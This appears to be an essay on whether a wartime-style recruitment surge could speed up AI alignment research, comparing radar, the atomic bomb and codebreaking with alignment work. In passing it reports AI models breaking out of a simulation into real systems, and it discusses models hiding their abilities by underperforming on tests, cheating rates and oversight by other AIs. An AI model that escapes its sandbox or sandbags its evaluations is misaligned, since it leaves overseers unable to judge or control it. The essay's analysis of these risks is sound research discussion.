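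Leike grants part of this. He reports that his team made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks despite working on them for much of 2025, and he expects that work on superhuman models will feel like optimizing for a test that people can't inspect and don't fully trust. But he says that decisions requiring taste take up very little of his team's time. That may be true, but a decision that takes an afternoon can determine whether the next month's experiments mean anything. One commenter on Leike's post objects that his safeguards assume people can find the judgment calls and check them, when judgment calls run through the whole research process.

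Carlsmith, in an essay on automating alignment research, offers a way to sort out this disagreement. He distinguishes three kinds of research by how people evaluate it:

- In "number go up" research, people try to improve a score, such as PGR or the rate at which a model cheats.
- In normal science, they also have to judge whether an experiment was well designed and what it implies, but further experiments can show that they were wrong. Carlsmith puts a lot of alignment research here, including much of the study of what goes on inside models.
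- In conceptual research, they can only think and argue. Examples include identifying new threats, clarifying what an agent is and planning an overall strategy.

Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about evaluating the experimental work, because people have a good record of doing so in physics and biology. He is much less optimistic about conceptual research, where people disagree persistently. He suspects that developers can build a trustworthy AI alignment researcher mostly through experiments, and that this AI would then help them test ways of evaluating the conceptual work. But he accepts that the argument for the AI's safety would itself be partly conceptual.

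Carlsmith's middle category matters most for a surge. It falls between problems with a clean score and problems that rest on argument alone, and covers research in which experiments gradually expose mistakes. Physicists are used to this kind of research, but Carlsmith's optimism depends on having enough time to run the further experiments.

### The same model without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents two research questions with no score to optimize. Each question came from a good paper that was not yet public. One paper, whose authors included Africa, was about the structure of the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was about detecting that a model's data had changed since its training. The agents had to write a paper worthy of a leading conference, with six days, $3,000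 for running the AI model and a separate budget for experiments. Researchers from the original teams graded the results.

Both got clear rejections, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6. The main experiments used Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that beat the specialists' ideas in the August study.

The agents had the technical skills they needed. They did all the engineering without help, ran hundreds of experiments and began with hypotheses much like the original authors' own. But they dropped the ambitious ones after small, weak tests. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tried six statistics for detecting changed data, found that none worked, and argued that no such detector was possible. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called the inference "a huge leap."

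AI reviewers gave the agents feedback that raised many of the same objections as the human experts and, in the agents' own review process, never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and they stopped with more than half of their AI budget unspent. The written criticism showed that something was wrong but not which changes would improve the work, and the agents rarely started over.

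Two papers are a tiny sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. The standard was higher too, since these agents had to match months of expert work, while the August agents only had to beat untested ideas. Even so, when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with an OpenAI model, they found most of the same failures.

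A score doesn't guarantee quick progress, either. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which agents had to invent a training technique as good as one that people had recently published. The agents could measure their gains and spent thousands of dollars' worth of computing on experiments, but the best achieved 15 percent of the human technique's improvement. A score helps most when ordinary trial and error can reach a good answer.

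### Which safety tasks resemble wartime problems?

Much of a surge's work would be harder to score than a task measured by PGR but easier to score than an open-ended paper. The table lists tasks from most to least similar to scored wartime problems.

| Task | What people can check | Nearest wartime case |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing a known failure | Whether the failure becomes rarer, in old tests and new ones | The torpedo's contact exploder, once crews could reproduce the fault on steel plates |
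| Running evaluations | Whether someone ran the test properly and counted correctly | Butt's study of the bombing photographs |
| Security engineering | Whether a particular attack gets through | Enigma |
| Designing measures | Whether a second measure agrees with the first | The torpedo's depth recorder |
| Judging overall risk | Very little before the system is in use | Predicting how bombing would affect German morale |

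Fixing a known failure comes first because of the August study. Most of the difficulty is in noticing the failure and building good tests for it, which someone else has already done by the time the recruits arrive.

Running evaluations suits newcomers nearly as well, but it is becoming harder. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Setting up a test can require experience too, as Anthropic learned when models that had been told they were in a simulation broke into real systems.

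In security engineering, an attacker who gets in knows it at once, much as the codebreakers at Bletchley Park knew when they had the right key. But a defender who sees no intruders may still have been breached, as the Germans were when they kept using Enigma while the British read their messages. Defenders can hire attackers and learn from them, so recruits with security experience could be useful within weeks. They would find particular holes but could not show that none were left.

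Designing measures is harder for a newcomer, because a bad measure can produce good-looking numbers for years. Judging overall risk is hardest, because it requires deciding how much all the other work is worth. Bowkis and colleagues argue that mistakes in this judgment may not come to light until after deployment.

### Do results from agents carry over to people?

The two Anthropic studies show that some alignment problems give fast feedback and that capable workers can use it. This removes one objection to a surge, which is that nobody working on alignment can tell whether they are making progress.

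These results show much less about how quickly a physicist could learn the work. The agents were new to the problem, but their training had already exposed them to a great deal of machine learning. Chen and colleagues also had other agents prepare a survey of earlier methods. When they removed the survey in a single trial on sycophancy, the share of the gap that the agents closed fell from 29.4 to 20.7 percent. Existing knowledge seems to have helped even agents that could try a new method every hour or so.

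The agents' failures on open-ended questions also don't show that people would fail in the same way. One wouldn't expect an experienced physicist to give up on a good idea after one weak experiment, or to stop with half the budget unspent, as the agents did. Recruits might be most valuable for the judgment the agents lacked, if that judgment carries over to an unfamiliar subject.

Cost is a bigger problem for the idea of a surge. Chen and colleagues paid their human contributors $150 an hour, while an agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the computers that trained the models. On problems with a good measure of success, an emergency project would probably buy more agents before it hired thousands of physicists. That would leave the recruits to design measures and judge risk, where feedback is worst and where they would least resemble the newcomers at the Rad Lab.

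*An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. Contestants have cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes across 77 records since May 2024, and only four of those records are labeled as AI-assisted. This shows how well people can do in an open contest with a clear score, but the contestants may have known a lot about machine learning before they entered.

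Organizations have also recruited for something like a surge. Leike, then at OpenAI, said in AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) that his team particularly wanted machine-learning researchers and engineers who had not worked much on alignment. He thought they could have a very large impact. But these recruits would be changing topics within their own discipline, a much smaller change than moving from nuclear physics to radar.

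A funder could test the longer move. METR's *AI R&D Evaluation Report* describes seven research tasks on which people and AI agents start from the same solution, with the same equipment and a way to score their progress. The funder could turn the failures from the August study into similar tasks, then give a few dozen physicists and cryptographers a month and unlimited scored attempts to beat the 28 specialists' ideas. A second group could try to design a test for a failure that has no benchmark yet, and experienced researchers could check whether the test measures what it is supposed to.

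## Did wartime recruits come from more mature fields?

The physicists and cryptographers in such a test would each bring knowledge from a source field, the discipline they trained in before moving to the emergency problem. A source field can be mature while the emergency problem is new. By 1942 nuclear physicists had decades of results, but nobody had built an atomic bomb, and nobody sustained a nuclear chain reaction until that December. A mature source field helps only as far as its knowledge applies to the new problem. Statistics, for example, is older than nuclear physics, but it has no theorem about a language model's goals.

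### What the bomb and radar inherited

Martin and Halina call it a myth that the Manhattan Project was a triumph of nuclear physics. They argue that the hard science came first, and that the project needed very little new nuclear physics to reach its goals.

Much of the physics behind the atomic bomb was fairly recent. James Chadwick discovered the neutron in 1932. The next year Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, realized that if an element released two neutrons for each one it absorbed, the reaction would keep doubling. After 80 doublings, about 10²⁴ nuclei would react at once, the number in about half a kilogram of uranium. But Szilard did not know which element would do this. The answer came with the discovery of fission in late 1938, which the American Institute of Physics's *Nuclear Fission, 1938-1942* calls totally unanticipated.

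Physicists confirmed fission in January 1939, and *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the US government's 1945 account of the atomic bomb project, describes immediate interest in its military use. By the summer of 1940 they could state the problem fairly clearly but, according to the report's chapter *Statement Of The Problem*, still could not tell whether a chain reaction was possible.

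Physics was a mature field, but the problem of building an atomic bomb was less than four years old when the Army took it on. A crash project in 1937 would have had equally able physicists but no bomb to work on, because fission had not yet been discovered. Martin and Halina also slightly overstate how finished the science was. In 1944, physicists at Los Alamos found that plutonium from reactors emitted too many stray neutrons for a gun-type bomb, and the laboratory had to turn to implosion. They could discover this in time because they knew from prewar physics what to measure.

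Even with good theory, the Manhattan Project did not find the fastest route. A commenter on *Manhattan project for aligned AI* argues that centrifuges could have produced the uranium about a year sooner if anyone had thought of an improvement that came later. The project could at least try several enrichment methods at once, since they all made the same product and anyone could measure how much. Irving also wants a portfolio of approaches to alignment, but he writes in *Reflections on AISI* (2026) that no single bet is very likely to work.

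Radar was closer to a finished technology when the war began. In 1925 two American physicists, Gregory Breit and Merle Tuve, sent short radio pulses into the upper atmosphere and timed the echoes. A pulse that returns after a thousandth of a second has traveled 300 kilometers, so whatever reflected it is 150 kilometers away. Radar measures the distance to an aircraft in the same way, and Britain already had a chain of radar stations on its coast at the start of the war. The Rad Lab's nuclear physicists were new to microwaves, but many had built amplifiers, particle counters and powerful radio-frequency equipment for their own experiments, and much of that practical skill carried over to radar.

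Bush based a policy argument on this inheritance. In *Science the Endless Frontier* (1945), he compared basic research to capital that a country has to build up before it can draw on it. In the letter requesting that report, Roosevelt credited OSRD with "applying existing scientific knowledge" to the technical problems of war. The letter isn't independent support, because Bush's associates helped draft it. But the basic science behind radar and the bomb did come before the wartime work, as Bush's argument implies.

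### Recruits without a theory

Some wartime recruits became useful quickly without much established theory to draw on. Operational research, the scientific study of how armed forces use their people and equipment, hardly existed before the war. Blackett's first group, which worked on anti-aircraft guns, included physiologists, mathematicians, an astrophysicist and a surveyor. C. H. Waddington, an embryologist, later led the section that studied how aircraft hunted submarines.

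These recruits mostly brought scientific method and simple statistics. Blackett's naval group noticed that convoys averaging 32 ships had lost 2.5 percent of them, while convoys averaging 54 had lost only 1.1 percent. That is 0.8 and 0.6 ships per convoy, so the number lost hardly depended on the convoy's size. This was partly because a convoy with twice as many ships covers about twice the area but has a perimeter only about 1.4 times as long, so it doesn't need twice as many escorts. Another physicist, E. J. Williams, found that air crews set their depth charges to explode too deep. They had chosen the depth a submarine might reach if it saw the aircraft early, but they couldn't tell where a submarine was once it had dived that far. The submarines they had a real chance of hitting were still near the surface.

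Neither discovery required a theory of submarine warfare. The researchers had records of many attacks, everyone agreed that sinking submarines and saving ships were good, and crews could try a new setting on their next patrol.

Codebreaking seems an even better counterexample, because Bletchley Park employed classicists and chess players. Dilly Knox, one of its leading codebreakers, had reconstructed damaged Greek papyri, which, like codebreaking, involves recovering a text from fragments. Classicists were also useful because they could learn languages. A group of them learned enough Japanese in six months to work on intercepted messages, although experts had expected this to take years.

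Bletchley Park's work on Enigma, however, began with substantial Polish help. The mathematician Marian Rejewski had used the theory of permutations to work out the machine's wiring in 1932, and in 1939 the Poles gave their methods and copies of the machine to Britain and France. The German Lorenz cipher machine is a cleaner test, because nobody at Bletchley Park had seen one. After a German operator's mistake exposed a long stretch of key, William Tutte, who had studied chemistry before turning to mathematics, took a few months to work out the machine's structure, finishing by early 1942.

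| Problem | Established theory at the start | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Microwave radar | Strong | Fast |
| Atomic bomb | Strong | Fast for parts, very limited for the whole weapon |
| Enigma | Some, largely from Poland | Within minutes |
| Antisubmarine tactics | Little | Fairly fast, from combat records |
| Effect of bombing on German morale | Little | Slow and unreliable |
| Fixing a known failure in an AI model | Little | Fast |
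| Judging what a new AI model will do with real power | Little | Possibly none until too late |

Antisubmarine researchers lacked theory, but good feedback seems to have made up for it. The bomb project lacked feedback and seems to have succeeded by relying on good theory instead. Scientists working on German morale had neither and did badly. These cases are too few to establish a general rule, but they help show which parts of AI safety most resemble successful wartime work.

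### What other fields supply to AI safety

Machine learning is the obvious field to recruit from, and its researchers already know how to train models and run experiments. But it is less mature than nuclear physics was, because its practitioners can do more than its theory can explain. Martin and Halina observed in 2019 that nobody understood the principles behind intelligence, biological or artificial. Engineers have since built far more capable systems, but they still have no theory that predicts what aims a model will acquire in training.

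Security researchers habitually assume that someone is trying to fool them, and cryptographers define exactly what that adversary can do. Researchers have already borrowed one such definition, the "covert adversary," who cheats only if the chance of getting caught is low enough. It suits a developer who might secretly break an agreement on AI. It is harder to apply to an AI model, because someone first has to find out whether the risk of getting caught affects the model's behavior. Statisticians can design fair comparisons and estimate how often a test errs, but they need someone to tell them what is worth measuring.

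Mathematics can expose a gap in a plan before anyone runs an experiment. Debate is a training method that Irving helped invent. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person judges, in the hope that judging is easier than answering. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that earlier theory mostly assumed the debaters already knew how the judge decides. They ask how the debaters would learn this, and find cases in which opposing debaters can never learn the right answers but cooperating ones could after a fixed number of mistakes.

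The paper also considers a judge who is sometimes wrong. In some problems, a learner with a perfect judge makes at most *d* mistakes, but if the judge errs in *k* rounds, every learner makes at least some constant times *d* × *k* mistakes. In ordinary online learning, where a system predicts an answer and then sees the correct one, *k* errors in the answers it is shown add only about *k* mistakes, plus terms that grow more slowly. If *d* is 10 and the constant is one, a judge who is wrong once in a hundred rounds could leave the system wrong once in ten. This is a useful warning about debate, but people would still have to measure how often real judges err and whether real problems are as bad as the ones in the proof.

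Economists have a mature theory of how to deal with people whose motives are hidden. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) applies it to AI models, which can hide an ability by doing badly on a test but cannot fake an ability they lack. If more capable models are also less biased against their users' interests, the designer of the tests can do as well as if she knew each model's abilities and aims. If more capable models are more biased, testing is useless in the paper's simplified setting, and she should give every model the same permissions. The theory can't establish which case describes real models, and that is a large part of what alignment researchers want to know.

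### Yudkowsky's doubt about geniuses

Yudkowsky doubts that talent transfers well between fields. In his list of lethal problems, published by MIRI, he writes that funders can't pay accomplished geniuses from other fields $5 million each and expect great alignment work. He argues that tight feedback makes genius easy to recognize in those fields, but that these people might not do equally well without it. They may also have chosen their field because success there is easy to see. He thinks any given genius probably lacks the abilities that alignment requires, because those abilities are rare. He adds that neither the recruits nor the funders could tell good work from bad.

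The Rad Lab's physicists moved from one field with tight feedback to another, so their work doesn't address his point. The dispute over bombing is closer to what he has in mind. Lindemann, an accomplished physicist, was badly wrong about morale, while equally accomplished scientists immediately saw several of the flaws in his forecast. A background in physics evidently didn't determine who would reason well about a problem with poor feedback.

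Yudkowsky offers no data, and part of his argument is hard to test. He says that funders would need him to evaluate everything himself, so a skeptic could dismiss any amount of good work by newcomers as work that only looks good. He also makes concessions that people who quote him tend to leave out. He gives talented people better odds if they are genuinely interested and have done their reading, especially if they are in their twenties. Later in the list, he imagines a better-prepared world in which half the people entering string theory went into alignment instead and made real progress. String theorists get almost no feedback from experiments, so they may be unusually suited to alignment. He seems to object less to outsiders as such than to recruiting them late and for the wrong kind of achievement.

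MATS is a research fellowship that matches newcomers to AI safety with experienced mentors. Until recently, its applicants took a timed coding test, a kind of task with very tight feedback. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* reports that the test predicted admission fairly well in three cohorts. A randomly chosen admitted applicant outscored a randomly chosen rejected one 70 to 78 percent of the time. Among the fellows, however, scores had almost no relation to how mentors rated their work. The rank correlations were −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02, where 1 would mean perfect agreement.

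Yudkowsky would predict this, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Only admitted fellows have ratings, and those admitted with a low coding score probably had other strengths, which would hide any advantage from coding well. The mentors' ratings may also be imprecise. MATS (2026) found that scores for four supposedly different qualities were so closely correlated that mentors seemed to be recording a single overall impression.

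### How soon do newcomers produce work?

Some newcomers produce papers within months. Fellows in the Anthropic Fellows Program work for four months and need no doctorate or earlier experience in machine learning. Some successful fellows came from physics, mathematics and cybersecurity. Anthropic reports that more than 200 people have taken part. Over 65 percent have published work from the fellowship. Anthropic earlier reported that over 80 percent of fellows in earlier cohorts had produced papers. The newer figure may be lower because it counts only published work and because recent fellows may not have had time to publish.

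MATS fellowships last ten weeks, and publication takes longer. In the data behind MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, 12 of the 87 fellows in the latest cohort had published something after about six months. In the previous cohort, 57 of 96 had published, as had 57 of the 75 fellows who had roughly two years to do so.

These results are encouraging for a surge, but the fellows had a lot of help with the hardest part, which is choosing a research question. Anthropic's mentors pitch project ideas, and the fellows pick one and shape it with a mentor. Publishing in four months on a question that an expert proposed shows that technical skill carries over quickly, but learning to choose the question may take much longer. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and heard that three months is often too short to tell independent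 researchers from people who do well only under close supervision.

A publication is also a proxy for progress, and people disagree about how good a proxy it is. A commenter on *AI safety undervalues founders* complains that half the fellows finishing MATS could not really say why AI might threaten humanity's existence, but allows that they may be better machine-learning researchers than earlier fellows. Both could be true, and a surge could easily produce more skilled researchers who don't understand the risk, on a larger scale.

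The UK's Alignment Project tried to recruit established researchers. In *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference*, Irving (2025) told an online forum for mathematicians that a core aim was to bring more experts in complexity theory and other areas of theory into safety work, including people new to it. The official call for applications also invited researchers who had never considered the topic. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 42 countries. Expert reviewers and a moderation board chose 60 projects, in fields such as mathematics, economics and cognitive science.

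The project opened in July 2025, and the government announced the awards on February 20, 2026, in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Bergemann and colleagues, who had one of the grants, dated their paper September 2, a little over six months after the awards and more than a year after the project opened. They label the paper preliminary. The Rad Lab, by contrast, had a radar set on the roof in less than three months. An emergency project could hand out money faster, but it would have less time to find out which proposals made sense.

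These recruits are not a random sample of scientists. In its summer 2026 round, MATS offered places to about 120 of some 2,200 applicants. A surge needing thousands of people would have to accept many whom MATS turns away, and nobody knows how well those people would do. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work* (2026), Laura Thomas-Walters examined 17 programmes and found that none had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other control group. She points out that 30 percent of MATS alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend, and that people so motivated might have entered the field anyway.

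Thomas-Walters proposes comparing applicants who just made the cutoff with those who just missed it, eighteen months later. Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that the fellowship's main aim is to get talented people into the field faster, and that there is little time to experiment with admissions. But her main proposal uses past records, so it would not require turning away anyone good. Planners of a surge would also learn how the next tier of recruits turns out, which they badly need to know. Thomas-Walters is an evaluation specialist who is new to AI safety, so her audit is a small example of a mature method that an outsider could apply almost at once, much as Butt did with the bombing photographs.

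### Who would train the recruits?

The people MATS interviewed described a shortage of senior researchers who can supervise others. Each can mentor only a few juniors before quality suffers, so organizations with money to hire still look for people who need little supervision. Interviewees find research taste, which includes picking promising questions and knowing what to drop, the hardest skill to teach. They also expect AI to reduce the demand for junior technical work within two to five years. If that happens, an emergency project will have the least need for recruits in the jobs they can learn fastest.

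A rough calculation shows how this could limit a surge. Suppose 300 researchers can each train three recruits a year, which is generous given that MATS has about 100 part-time mentors for 120 fellows. Training 10,000 recruits at once would take about 3,300 mentors. If half of each year's trainees could become mentors themselves, the field would pass that number in three years. If only one in ten could, it would take ten years. How soon recruits can teach matters more here than how many there are, and nobody has good data on that.

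The Rad Lab took on thousands of people but had far too few microwave experts to teach them. A beginner whose radar set missed a plane could see the mistake without asking anyone. Fast feedback reduces the need for mentors, so AI safety's shortage of mentors is partly due to poor feedback.

*Industrializing a small field*, an August 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, recommends that AI safety funders change how they recruit. Once Bush had Roosevelt's backing, he personally recruited a handful of senior academics, including the presidents of MIT and Harvard, who brought in other physicists. AI safety funders mostly publish a call for applications and wait. The post suggests that they identify the missing expertise, approach the leading people in the nearest field and offer grants large enough to redirect whole research groups. Its example is Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell, who developed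 the idea of the covert adversary. The post reports no public sign that any AI safety funder had asked them to do more.

This could relieve some of the pressure on mentors, because a professor who changes direction brings students and already knows how to supervise them. It would still require people who understand alignment. AISI's *The Alignment Project* offers grantees an alignment expert to discuss ideas with, and these experts come from the same small group that everyone else wants as mentors, though one of them might be able to advise a whole research group instead of two or three fellows. Funders would also have to know which fields to approach. The committee that chose nuclear physicists for the Rad Lab had a magnetron to show them.

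## How much warning and authority did wartime organizers have?

The British had a magnetron to show the Americans in September 1940 because they had been working on radar for more than five years. Accounts of how quickly wartime newcomers got results usually measure from the newcomers' arrival. To be useful for planning an AI safety surge, they would have to measure from when someone first had reason to worry, because other people spent the years in between working out what the newcomers should do.

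| | First warning | First organized work | Mass recruitment | First operational use | From warning to use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British radar | Early 1935 | May 1935 | From September 1939 | September 1939 | About 4½ years |
| Enigma | 1928 | 1928 in Poland, with success from 1932 | From September 1939 in Britain | 1940 in Britain | About 12 years |
| Atomic bomb | December 1938 | October 1939 | 1942 | August 1945 | 6 years 8 months |
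| American war research in general | September 1939 | June 1940 | Late 1940 to late 1941 | January 1943, for the proximity fuze | 3 years 4 months |

Some of these dates depend on judgment. OSRD ran hundreds of projects, for example, and some American radar was in use before the fuze shot down its first plane. But no reasonable choice of dates would reduce any of the lead times to a few months.

British radar grew out of concern about bombers. In early 1935, according to Radar Pages' *Radar Personalities*, the Air Ministry's director of research set up a committee under Tizard to study how recent scientific advances could strengthen air defense. The ministry had also asked Robert Watson-Watt, a radio scientist, whether a radio beam could disable an aircraft, and he quickly showed that it could not. On February 12, according to the UK Solar System Data Centre's *1935*, he drafted a memo proposing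 to use radio to detect aircraft instead.

Hugh Dowding, who had to commit the money, wanted a simple demonstration first. On February 26, two weeks after the memo, Watson-Watt and his colleague Arnold Wilkins used a BBC transmitter's signal to detect a bomber as far as eight miles away, according to Penley's *Early Radar History*. Dowding then committed £10,000, and by May 13 four scientists had moved to the Suffolk coast to begin work, according to Bournemouth University's *Radar Recollections*. When the war broke out, 21 stations were ready along Britain's coasts.

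The German military began using Enigma in 1928, and the Polish Cipher Bureau started trying to break it the same year. It succeeded in December 1932, after hiring three young mathematicians. The National Cryptologic Foundation's *"On This Date in History" Calendar* (2022) dates the first solution to December 1, while the Polish Foreign Intelligence Agency's *History of the device's creation* dates it to December 31 and credits documents that a French intelligence officer brought to Warsaw on December 8. Either way, the Poles had more than six years of experience with the machine when they shared their methods in July 1939. Britain began bringing in large numbers of codebreakers less than two months later.

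In both cases a few people solved the central problem, and large-scale recruitment came years later. The recruits of 1939 joined projects that already worked. The Rad Lab's recruits were in a similar position because the British had given the lab the component it most needed.

### Warning without preparation

A long warning helps only if someone acts on it. In 1936 the US Army's General Staff halved its spending on research and development because it thought its weapons were good enough, according to the National Academies' *The Academy in World War II*. In January 1941 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences reported that the Navy's submarine detectors were unreliable, and blamed inadequate basic research since the First World War. German submarines had nearly cut off Britain's supplies in that war, so the Navy had known about the threat for more than twenty years.

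In the best-documented case, uranium, some of the world's most able physicists gave warnings that reached the president. In March 1939, three months after the discovery of fission, George Pegram of Columbia University arranged for Enrico Fermi to meet Navy officials, who asked to be kept informed. Albert Einstein signed his letter to Roosevelt in August. Alexander Sachs, an economist who knew the president, presented it on October 11, and a new Advisory Committee on Uranium met ten days later under Lyman Briggs, the head of the National Bureau of Standards.

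The committee recommended buying four tons of graphite and fifty tons of uranium oxide. The government's first payment, in February 1940, was $6,000. In April the committee learned that the Germans had set aside a large part of a Berlin research institute for uranium work, but it made no definite recommendations because it was waiting for a measurement on carbon. The first contract under Bush's new organization, for $40,000, came in November. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)* records that by November 1941 the government had approved 16 uranium projects worth about $300,000. By then it had also approved several million dollars for the year-old Rad Lab.

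### Why Bush hesitated

Bush was an accomplished engineer and inventor who was open to strange ideas, but he had no disinterested expert to ask about fission. The field was so new that the only experts were the people who wanted money to study it. They might have been right that a bomb was possible in principle and still have badly underestimated how hard it was to build.

The organizers also did not all believe in the bomb. Gosling (2010), in *The Manhattan Project*, quotes Fermi's view in 1939 that there was "little likelihood of an atomic bomb." The leaders of Bush's committee disagreed about whether the work had any military value. As late as September 1941, Conant said he had argued for shelving it until after the war (quoted in the Nuclear Museum's *Moving Forward*, 2014).

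The physicists could not settle the matter with one cheap demonstration, as Watson-Watt had. They knew by March 1940 that slow neutrons split uranium-235, but a bomb needed a chain reaction with fast neutrons, because a slow-neutron reaction would blow the metal apart before much of it had reacted. To test whether fast neutrons could sustain a chain reaction, they needed samples enriched in uranium-235, and a single instrument of the kind available in 1940 would have taken 27,000 years to separate one gram.

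In the spring of 1941 Bush asked the National Academy of Sciences for a review. Arthur Compton, a physicist at the University of Chicago, led it. Compton's *Report of the Uranium Committee* recommended six months of intensified work, after which a similar committee should look at the results and decide whether to expand the work or give it up. One experiment, costing $65,000, would compare beryllium with carbon as a material for slowing neutrons. Another, costing $174,000, would show whether uranium and carbon could sustain a chain reaction.

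Compton's committee thought that a chain reaction was perhaps eighteen months away, given enough support, and that nobody should expect a bomb before 1945. Both forecasts proved accurate. Physicists in Chicago produced the reaction eighteen and a half months later, and the first bomb exploded in July 1945. But Bush was disappointed, because he wanted evidence that uranium would matter in a war he expected the country to enter soon. He also had good reason to distrust the bomb forecast, since the committee considered only bombs that used slow neutrons, which would not have worked. A second committee, with engineers added, reported in July 1941 that it could promise no immediate applications.

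### What changed the decision

A few days after that second report, Bush and Conant received a draft from Britain's MAUD Committee, a group of scientists studying whether a nuclear weapon was possible. The draft contained a specific design with numbers that other physicists could check. The committee maintained that sufficiently pure uranium-235 would sustain a chain reaction with fast neutrons, that about ten kilograms would be enough for an enormous explosion, and that a bomb small enough for existing aircraft could be ready in about two years.

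American experiments also suggested that a bomb was feasible. At Berkeley, Glenn Seaborg had shown by May that plutonium was 1.7 times as likely to fission as uranium-235, which suggested a second route to a bomb. New measurements of uranium-235 made Compton and Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, confident enough to ask for a third review. Its members did not see the British report, so when they also concluded that a bomb was feasible, Bush had two independent assessments that agreed. Their agreement was stronger evidence than if both groups had relied on the same document, just as independent tests of an AI model are stronger evidence than tests that share a flaw.

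The third review, of November 6, 1941, still left much uncertain. It estimated that 2 to 100 kilograms of uranium-235 would be needed and that separating enough of it would cost $50 million to $100 million. When Compton asked the engineers on the committee how long the whole project would take and how much it would cost, they refused to guess. He suggested three to five years and some hundreds of millions of dollars, and nobody objected. The time was about right, but the project cost around $2 billion.

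Bush saw Roosevelt on October 9 without waiting for this review. He summarized the British findings and stressed how uncertain everything was. Roosevelt told him to move as fast as possible on research but to come back before starting production. The president's handwritten approval of the next stage is dated January 19, 1942, 37 months after the discovery of fission. The United States used the bomb 42 months later, so nearly half the time between discovery and use had passed before the government committed itself.

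Bush's approach looks fairly sensible. The $300,000 approved by November 1941 was at most 0.6 percent of what Compton's committee expected uranium separation to cost, and the early experiments helped him decide whether to spend the rest. The delay of more than three months in finding the first $6,000 is much harder to defend, because a government can usually afford to test a strange claim sooner, even when it can't tell whether the claim is true.

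### Could an official judge an alignment project?

People in AI safety have compared Bush's position with that of a future official. They imagine a small group of frightened computer scientists who say AGI is a few years away and the government must put enormous resources into their plan for building it safely. The scientists can't say exactly how long they have or what the plan will cost. Other equally qualified safety researchers think the danger is overblown or the plan will fail. The official seems to have little choice but to do what Bush did and look for smaller experiments that would suggest who is right.

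Some alignment researchers think this official would be much worse off than Bush, because nobody has a mature science of how AI systems think. Their argument goes like this:

1. Suppose governments manage to stop AI development and must decide which teams may continue.
2. If several teams could explain in detail how existing models work, and had used that understanding to predict strange failures in advance, officials could follow the scientific consensus. This would be difficult but perhaps manageable.
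3. Without such a science, officials will hear a jumble of claims. One company points to how rarely its model says anything offensive. Another has tests in which its model fails to deceive people. A third plans to have AI systems watch one another.
4. The safest answer may be that nobody understands these systems well enough to continue, but none of the companies applying for permission will give that answer.
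5. The companies that want to continue have money and status, and a regulator who can't say exactly what is missing will find it hard to keep refusing. Officials will therefore probably approve a plan that doesn't work.

Watson-Watt's experience supports the second step. The Air Ministry asked him about death rays, and he could rule them out with a calculation because the physics of radio was mature. Otherwise, the ministry might have spent years on them.

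Critics object that AI has become more scientific now that researchers have capable systems to experiment on, and that a field can be a science without elegant laws, as chemistry shows. The usual reply is that chemists can predict much of what their compounds will do, while AI developers mostly find out what a model does by running it. This seems right, but it makes the argument depend on how much prediction an official needs before acting. Bush acted even though estimates of how much uranium a bomb would take varied fiftyfold.

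The argument is also stronger for some decisions than for others. Bush mainly had to decide what to fund, and when he couldn't tell which method of producing bomb material would succeed, he paid for five. If four had failed, the country would have lost money and physicists' time. An official could fund alignment research in the same way without knowing which approach was right. But a government can't decide whether to release a dangerous system by trying five releases and keeping the one that goes well. Officials' ignorance would probably do less harm at the start of a surge, when they hand out money, than at the end, when they decide whether the recruits have succeeded.

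An official could ask for an easy experiment that the argument suggests. Before anyone tests a new model, each team would write down the unusual ways it expects the model to fail, and a team whose predictions repeatedly came true would deserve more trust. This would be better than judging teams by their reputations, but it would not show that a theory still holds for a more capable system with real power. Other alignment tests have the same limitation.

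### Powers to recruit

Wartime governments could compel people to serve, and the United States drafted more than ten million men. But the draft at first made it harder for OSRD to get scientists. According to the National Academies, the Selective Service System tended to conscript young scientists and engineers indiscriminately, and OSRD had to negotiate exemptions for the people its laboratories needed. Government officials also had to find out who was available. A national register of specialists eventually covered 690,000 people, but it wasn't fully working in April 1941, when Bush was already short of scientists to run his projects.

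OSRD mostly persuaded people and paid institutions. It could do this quickly because contractors usually started work weeks or months before anyone signed the contract. But even on the edge of a world war, the American government had to bargain with firms that owned the relevant expertise. Gross and Sampat recount that several companies refused Bush's first contracts because the government would have controlled all the patents. He eventually gave most companies the first right to patent what they invented and kept a free license for military use.

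Wartime organizers had some important advantages in bargaining. Nearly every scientist had friends or relatives in the armed forces, which Conant thought made people work harder than they otherwise could. The Army and Navy were the only customers that mattered. When two projects wanted the same people, someone could decide between them. In the spring of 1943, for example, Bush moved physicists and engineers to radar even though Los Alamos badly needed them. Most of the physicists came from universities, and few of them stood to lose money if a radar set failed.

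Many of the people who know most about a dangerous AI model work for the company that built it, and many own shares in that company. This does not make them dishonest, and some have resigned over safety, as the Anthropic researcher did in 2026. But a government that borrowed them to judge their employer's product would be asking them to risk their own savings, and excluding them would mean losing much of the available expertise.

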